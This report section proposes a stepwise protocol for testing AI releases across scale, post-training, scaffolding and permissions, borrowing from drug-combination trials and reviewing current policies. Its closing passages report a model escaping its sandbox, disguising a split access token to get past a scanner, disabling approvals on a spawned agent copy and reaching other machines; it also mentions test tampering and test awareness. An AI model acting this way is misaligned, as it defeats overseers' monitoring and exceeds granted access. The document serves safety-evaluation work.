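Searching the checkpoints takes few runs if the behaviour switches on once and stays. The developer tests the middle checkpoint, discards the half that cannot contain the switch, and repeats. With 53 checkpoints, this takes six tests. If the behaviour occurs in 8% of runs once present, 36 runs have a 95% chance of showing it at least once, so the search takes about 216 runs. But Huang and Cai's results show that sycophancy can rise and later fall, so this search could miss the right stage. Testing all 53 checkpoints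 would take about 1,900 runs, which is still much less compute than repeating the training.

Old test logs can also help show whether a change in scaffolding or permissions caused a new behaviour. Menzo and colleagues' framework saves every action in each run, so researchers can score old runs for something new without running the model again. A developer who finds an assistant deleting records could search the logs of earlier versions for the same behaviour.

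### How easily each axis can be reverted

A developer can confirm a suspected cause by experiment only if they can revert that change and keep the others. The four axes differ in how much work this takes because they build on one another. Permissions apply to a scaffold, the scaffold surrounds a post-trained model, and post-training starts from a pretrained one. Reverting a change may mean redoing whatever the developer built on it. The ranking below, from easiest to hardest to revert, is an inference from that structure.

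| Axis | Reverting it alone | What remains or is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Change a setting | Records already deleted and messages already sent |
| Scaffolding | Restore the earlier code or prompt | Notes that the new scaffold wrote to memory |
| Post-training | Return to a saved checkpoint, or repeat the training without the suspected part | Useful changes from the same stage |
| Scale | Apply the new post-training to the smaller model, then adjust the scaffold to fit | The larger model's abilities |

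The Claude Code case supports the position given to scaffolding. Anthropic could undo each of its three changes in an ordinary software release, but they stayed live for 34, 15 and 4 days, mostly because it took time to recognise the harm and find the cause.

Rolling back an entire release can be quick if the developer has kept the old model, its scaffold and its settings. OpenAI took about 24 hours to bring back the previous GPT-4o. A full rollback stops the behaviour whichever axis caused it, but it also removes every improvement in the release.

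Reverting post-training alone takes about as much work as reverting scale alone, since each usually requires a new round of post-training. Scale ranks last because the developer may also have to adapt the recipe and the scaffold to the smaller model. For example, Anthropic spent several weeks tuning Claude Code for Opus 4.7 before releasing the model, and the instruction that reduced coding quality was part of that work.

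Permissions are the easiest change to withdraw, but they may also cause the harm that is hardest to repair. For example, an owner can restore the approval step for database changes in a minute, but can recover records deleted in the meantime only if someone kept a backup.

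## In what order to raise the four axes

Developers can easily withdraw permissions but not a larger model, so the order in which they raise the axes determines how much work they lose after a bad result. Investigators who test drug combinations must also choose an order. Some hold an established drug at a fixed dose and raise the new one, some raise the drugs in turn, and some follow a sequence of combinations chosen before the trial.

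### How trials order their increases

Holding one drug fixed makes sense when patients already take it. *A dose-finding design for dual-agent trials with patient-specific doses for one agent* (Mozgunov, Cro and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of baclofen for opiate-dependent people who take methadone. Each patient stays on the methadone dose their doctor prescribed, and the investigators choose between 10, 30, 60 and 90 mg of baclofen. The trial produces a rule that gives, for any methadone dose, the baclofen dose whose DLT rate is most likely to be 15–25%. A developer whose customers run their own scaffolds could aim for a similar rule that gives the permissions a new model may have in each scaffold.

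Raising the drugs in turn lets a trial reach more of the grid. *A seamless Phase I/II platform design with a time-to-event efficacy endpoint* (Jaki, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach for AGILE, the British COVID-19 platform. Each escalation moves to a neighbouring combination and raises only one drug. If two neighbours are equally promising, the trial picks one at random. Every cohort has four patients on the combination and two controls, because COVID-19 symptoms can look like side effects. The target is the combination that adds 20 percentage points to the control group's risk.

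A developer can copy the control group by running the current release on the same tasks as each new cell. If a website or tool changes during testing and both versions start to fail, the new cell is probably not the cause.

Following a fixed path requires the least statistical work, but it depends on a guess about which drug does the most harm. Investigators can write such guesses down, assign them probabilities and still change course when the results contradict them.

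### Two drugs and a schedule

Mozgunov and colleagues did this in the trial that used POCRM beyond two drugs. It combines niraparib, an approved cancer drug, with an experimental drug called M1774. The investigators can vary three things:

- the daily dose of niraparib (100 or 200 mg)
- the daily dose of M1774 (30, 60, 90, 130 or 180 mg)
- the schedule of M1774, which patients take either every day or with breaks that roughly halve the total

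This gives 20 regimens. The target is a DLT risk between 20% and 35%.

The first patients did not receive the lowest regimen. They started on 200 mg of niraparib with 90 mg of M1774 every day, because the clinicians already had experience with each drug alone. The lower regimens are backups in case of unexpected harm. From that starting point, four rules limit each move:

- The model must give a probability below 25% that the next regimen's DLT risk exceeds 35%.
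- Only one of the three dimensions may go up at a time.
- Neither the single dose of M1774 nor its average weekly total may more than double.
- After a DLT in a cohort, neither the weekly total of M1774 nor the dose of niraparib may go up.

The table gives the options after the first three patients.

| DLTs | What the investigators may do next |
|---|---|
| 0 | Raise M1774 to 130 mg every day (the model's suggestion), or give 180 mg with breaks |
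| 1 | Give 130 mg with breaks (the model's suggestion), 60 mg every day, or a lower regimen |
| 2 | Use the one regimen with 200 mg of niraparib that the model still considers safe, or go down to 100 mg |
| 3 | Go down to 100 mg of niraparib and reduce the weekly total of M1774 |

A safety committee makes the final choice and can overrule the model. The 180 mg daily dose becomes available only after two clean cohorts.

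POCRM also needs a list of plausible orderings of the 20 regimens, from least to most toxic. The statisticians first presented orderings as strings of 20 numbers, which the clinicians found cumbersome. The statisticians then labelled each ordering with the assumption behind it, such as "niraparib matters most, then the schedule, then the total amount of M1774". The clinicians accepted ten of the 14 orderings. They rejected one of the standard orderings because it implied that niraparib was not the more toxic drug.

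The statisticians also needed a prior probability for each of the ten orderings. It is hard to judge how likely a ranking of 20 regimens is, so they asked clinicians to compare pairs. For example, the clinicians gave a 90% probability that, with 200 mg of niraparib, 30 mg of M1774 every day is more toxic than 60 mg with breaks, although the weekly totals are equal. For another pair they gave 50%. A computer search then found the ten prior probabilities that best matched these answers.

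In simulations with 48 patients, the design recommended a regimen within the target range in 68% of trials, averaged over 20 scenarios, and one that was too toxic in 21%. The corresponding figures for the 3+3 rule, applied to a single path through the regimens with 200 mg of niraparib, were 47% and 31%. Part of the gap comes from trial size, because the 3+3 trials stopped after 12 to 21 patients on average.

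The design did badly when the clinicians' beliefs were wrong. In one scenario, the best regimen paired the lower dose of niraparib with the highest dose of M1774, which was consistent with only the least favoured orderings. The design recommended an overly toxic regimen in 33% of trials. When the simulated committee sometimes picked another permitted regimen instead of the one the model ranked highest, this fell to 19%, and the average rate of correct recommendations across all scenarios stayed at 68%. An order based on expert judgement therefore needs some testing away from the expected path.

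### A protocol for 24 cells

The following protocol is an inference from these trials and from the AI measurements, not something a developer has published. It uses the programming assistant, with two levels on three of the axes and three levels of permissions:

- **Scale:** the current model, or one with ten times the pretraining compute.
- **Post-training:** the current recipe, or one that adds a reward for code that passes tests.
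- **Scaffolding:** the current software, or a version with a notebook that persists between sessions and a loop that retries after errors.
- **Permissions:** at level 1, the assistant asks before every command. At level 2, it runs commands and edits project files freely but asks before changing live data. At level 3, it also changes the live database without asking.

This makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 cells. If monotonicity held, it would rank the two cells in exactly half of the 276 pairs. Getting from the lowest cell to the highest takes five single steps. The two permission steps have a fixed order, so there are 5!/2! = 60 possible paths.

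On the recommended path, the developer first changes the weights, keeping the old scaffolding and the lowest permissions. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training sets, so this step covers both scale and post-training. The developer then changes the scaffolding and finally raises permissions one level at a time. The table compares this path with the reverse order.

| | Weights, scaffolding, permissions | Permissions, scaffolding, weights |
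|---|---|---|
| New cells with the widest permissions | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| New cells that run the final model | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Change to undo if the last step fails | A permission setting | A round of training |

The first row matters because new weights are the least predictable change. On the recommended path, a person reviews every command while the developer learns how the new model behaves. The reverse path leaves the new model free to change a live database on its first task.

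The second row matters because a scaffold's effect varies from model to model. Tests of the new scaffolding on the old model would give little information about the new model, so the developer would have to repeat them. If the developer changes the weights first, every later test uses the model that customers will get.

Scaffolding comes before permissions because the approval step is part of the scaffold. A new scaffold may enforce the permission limits badly, for example if its retry loop tries variations of a rejected command until one gets through. The developer should find such faults while the limits are still tight.

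Only two of the 60 paths fit this order, and they differ in whether scale or post-training changes first. Starting with scale lets the developer fall back on the larger model with the old recipe if the new one causes trouble, so the expensive pretraining isn't wasted. The chess result that reinforcement learning does more for heavily pretrained models may also apply to harmful habits, in which case testing the new recipe on the old model could understate its effect. A developer can still try the recipe on the old model as a pilot while the larger one is in pretraining.

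| Step | Change | Main tests | What halts the climb | Ablation after a stopping event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larger model, old recipe | Commands it proposes on the current release's tasks | Proposing to delete data outside the task | Repeat the post-training, to check for chance |
| 2 | New recipe | Sycophancy, and whether its code does the job or only passes the tests | Tampering with the tests | Repeat the stage without the new reward |
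| 3 | New scaffolding | Long sessions, with hostile notes planted in the notebook | Obeying a planted note, or getting around approval | Switch off the notebook, then the loop, then try the old model in the new scaffold |
| 4 | Permissions to level 2 | Whole sessions on copies of real projects | Changing files outside the project | Try level 2 with the old scaffold, then with the old model |
| 5 | Permissions to level 3 | Whole sessions on a copied database, then with a few customers who keep backups | Changing any record outside the task | Try level 3 with the old scaffold, then with the old model |

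Each halting behaviour also applies at all later steps. At level 1 a person can reject a dangerous command before it does harm, so the developer has to count the attempt. If the developer counted only completed deletions, the first three steps would look safe however badly the model behaved.

After a stopping event, the developer raises no axis until it has found the cause. This is stricter than the rule in the niraparib trial, where the single dose of M1774 may still rise after a DLT. The previous cell on the path already shows how the system behaves without the latest change. The ablations in the table test whether that change does harm by itself or only together with an earlier one. At steps 3 to 5, these ablations need no new training if the developer has kept the earlier models.

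Ablations need many runs when the event is rare, but replaying the tasks that produced it can reduce that number. If the behaviour returns in 20% of replays, and removing a component has no effect, the chance of 14 clean replays in a row is about 4%. A clean result applies only to the replayed tasks, so the developer still has to repeat the full batch of runs before moving up.

With a limit of 1 event in 1,000 runs, the five new cells need a total of 15,000 runs with no events. A release with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 in every cell would pass all five only 22% of the time. If the developer instead planned from the start to do 4,750 runs per cell and allow one event in each, the same release would pass 65% of the time, but testing would take 23,750 runs. Some behaviours, such as escaping from the test environment, should still stop the scaling at the first occurrence.

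The path visits six cells, including the starting one, and leaves out 18. If the notebook causes trouble that the developer cannot fix, they can return to the old scaffold and raise permissions there. Customers who combine the new model with another scaffold are also outside the tested path, so completing the path without problems does not by itself justify giving them level 3.

### Testing the highest cell first

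A developer could instead begin with the highest cell, using a simulated database and no real users. If 3,000 runs there are clean and monotonicity holds, the result covers all 24 cells with a fifth of the runs the path needs.

The methadone trial has a similar shortcut. Investigators may stop early and declare every dose of baclofen safe if they are more than 92.5% sure that the DLT risk is below 25% at the highest baclofen dose with 120 mg of methadone, since evidence from a high combination can cover lower ones. In a worked example without any DLTs, the trial reached that threshold after four groups of three patients had received the top dose. Mozgunov and colleagues warn that some of these patients must be on high doses of methadone, since the model may otherwise extrapolate badly from lower ones.

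Monotonicity is the weakest part of this argument for an AI system, because more scaffolding or post-training does not reliably raise risk. If scale and permissions do, the developer has to test the cell with the highest scale and permissions for each of the four combinations of post-training and scaffolding. Each test covers six cells, and the four tests take 12,000 runs. The highest cell's result applies to that cell even without monotonicity, but the developer needs monotonicity to extend it to the other versions that customers will use, such as one that keeps approvals on.

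Realism limits the result even for the highest cell. Suppose that the simulation reproduces only a share r of the situations that lead to stopping events in real use. After n clean runs, the upper bound on the real rate is about

3/(n × r)

With 3,000 runs and r = 20%, the bound is 0.5%, five times the intended limit. The developer does not know r, but can learn something about it from staged release by comparing how often common, minor mistakes occur in simulation and in limited use. Rare, serious behaviours may have a different r.

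A model may also notice that it is being tested. If it recognises a share d of n runs as tests and behaves well in those, only n × (1 − d) runs give any information. At d = 50%, 3,000 clean runs support a bound of 0.2%, and at d = 100% they support none. The problem is probably worst in the highest cell, which has the most capable model and a scaffold that lets it look around for longer. Testing lower cells does not remove the problem, but at those levels the developer can also watch the system do real work under close supervision.

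The simulated setting can also fail to contain the system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work for very long periods without help. In one evaluation, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit them to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then submitted its method publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met this restriction. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record entries used it.

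An event in the simulated highest cell is strong evidence of a problem, but a clean result is only weak evidence of safety. Once the weights are final, after step 2, the developer can run a few hundred simulated tests with the new scaffolding and level 3 permissions. If the true event rate is 1% and the simulation is realistic, 300 runs will probably produce at least one event before the developer does thousands more runs in the intermediate cells. If all the runs are clean, the developer continues raising the axes as planned.

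### Speed, retraining and late surprises

A five-step climb can be faster for software than for drugs because software tests can run side by side. In the niraparib trial, each cohort takes 28 days to assess, so 16 cohorts of three patients would take at least 448 days one after another. If a software run lasts an hour and the developer runs 100 at once, 15,000 runs take just over six days. The developer can also test all five cells in simulation at the same time and follow the strict order only when real customers use the system.

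This answer weakens as agents work for longer. With three-day sessions, the same 15,000 runs on 100 parallel copies would take 450 days, about as long as the drug trial. The developer would need many more copies or a looser limit. Shorter sessions are not a safe substitute, because OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long ones.

A release that changes both scale and post-training already needs one pretraining run and one round of post-training. Raising scale first adds only one more round, to apply the old post-training recipe to the larger model. That round usually takes little compute compared with pretraining, although heavy reinforcement learning can take much more.

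A developer who cannot afford that round can merge steps 1 and 2 and train the missing model only if a stopping event occurs. Combination trials usually forbid such a diagonal step, partly because it could harm patients. In the developer's case, a person still reviews every command, so an event would mainly cause delay. If one merged step in five produced an event, the developer would pay for the extra round a fifth of the time, but the release would be on hold during that round.

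Some behaviours appear only when all five increases are combined. Such a behaviour first appears in the last cell on all 60 paths, and the developer gets no warning from the clean results before it. The order still matters, because on the recommended path the developer can stop the behaviour by restoring the approval step, whereas on the reverse path the last change is the new training. The early simulated test of the highest cell may reveal the behaviour sooner, and step 5 begins with a copied database for the same reason.

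### What regulators and developers track now

The closest official counterpart to a grid of axes is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign it promise to run light evaluations at trigger points they define, and a fuller risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They must also update the assessment when a change gives them reason to doubt it. The Code's examples of trigger points and changes cover all four axes.

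| Axis | Examples in the Code |
|---|---|
| Scale | Training compute |
| Post-training | Stages of development, further post-training |
| Scaffolding | Access to more tools, new ways of building the model into other software |
| Permissions | Affordances (what the model has access to), the degree of human oversight |

If a company deliberately changes a model enough to need a new assessment, it must finish that assessment before offering the changed version. For its most capable models, it generally has to send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. The Code also lists staged access among the possible safeguards, where wider access depends on what monitoring finds.

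The Code does not require companies to raise one axis at a time. A company can change the model, its tools and its permissions together and assess the result once. Good enough tests would detect a problem, but they would not identify which change caused it. The closest the Code comes to an ablation is in its glossary, which suggests repeating evaluations while varying individual parts, such as the strength of the prompts or safeguards, as one way to show that a result is sound.

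Companies' own policies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, in effect since 8 July 2026, includes regular Risk Reports and rules for outside review. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February version, the reports explain why the company decided to continue development and deployment. An independent reviewer must examine a report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has heavily redacted the public text.

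One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI doubling the rate of progress in AI research, and Anthropic (2026) says in its log of policy changes that it clarified this wording. The threshold measures an outcome rather than any of the four axes, so a gain on any axis could contribute to crossing it. A developer therefore cannot avoid the threshold by improving the scaffold instead of the model, but crossing it would not show which increase was responsible.

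OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also uses thresholds. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the framework's second version in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares 12 companies' policies. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

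Most of the quoted thresholds do not depend on a particular axis, but one of the Critical thresholds for biology does. A model can reach it if someone can connect it to tools and equipment so that it makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. The matching cell has a capable model, a scaffold that includes laboratory tools, and permission to act alone. The same model without the tools might not qualify, and an evaluator who tested only the model would have to guess what it could do once connected.

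OpenAI's long-horizon model is an example of how these axes move in practice. OpenAI was already using it internally, on a limited basis and with monitoring, when the model began to behave in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured. In one case it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, but a scanner detected an access token, a kind of password, in its command and blocked it. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while the program ran. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was avoiding the scanner. Each action could look acceptable alone, so OpenAI concluded that it had to monitor whole sessions.

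OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows each session and can pause it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. In this report's terms, the training belongs to the post-training axis and the monitor to scaffolding. Because the monitor also reduces what the model can do without asking, OpenAI had in effect moved down the permissions axis before restoring access.

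To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited internal access, and on 20 July 2026 reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. OpenAI notes that a replay does not always reproduce the original behaviour, because of chance and imperfect reconstruction, so where the safeguards caught nothing, there may have been nothing to catch. OpenAI gives no separate results for the retraining and the monitor, so we cannot tell how much each one helped.

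Some of the behaviour that the safeguards missed shows that an agent can move itself up the permissions axis while its settings stay the same. In one replay, the model needed a command-line tool and started a second copy of a coding agent to reach it. It turned off approval prompts for that copy, although the task did not require this. In another, it logged in to the same user's other machines and tried to reach some belonging to other employees, without a good reason. A developer who raises permissions in steps therefore has to check the logs at each step for what the system did without asking, as well as what its settings allowed.
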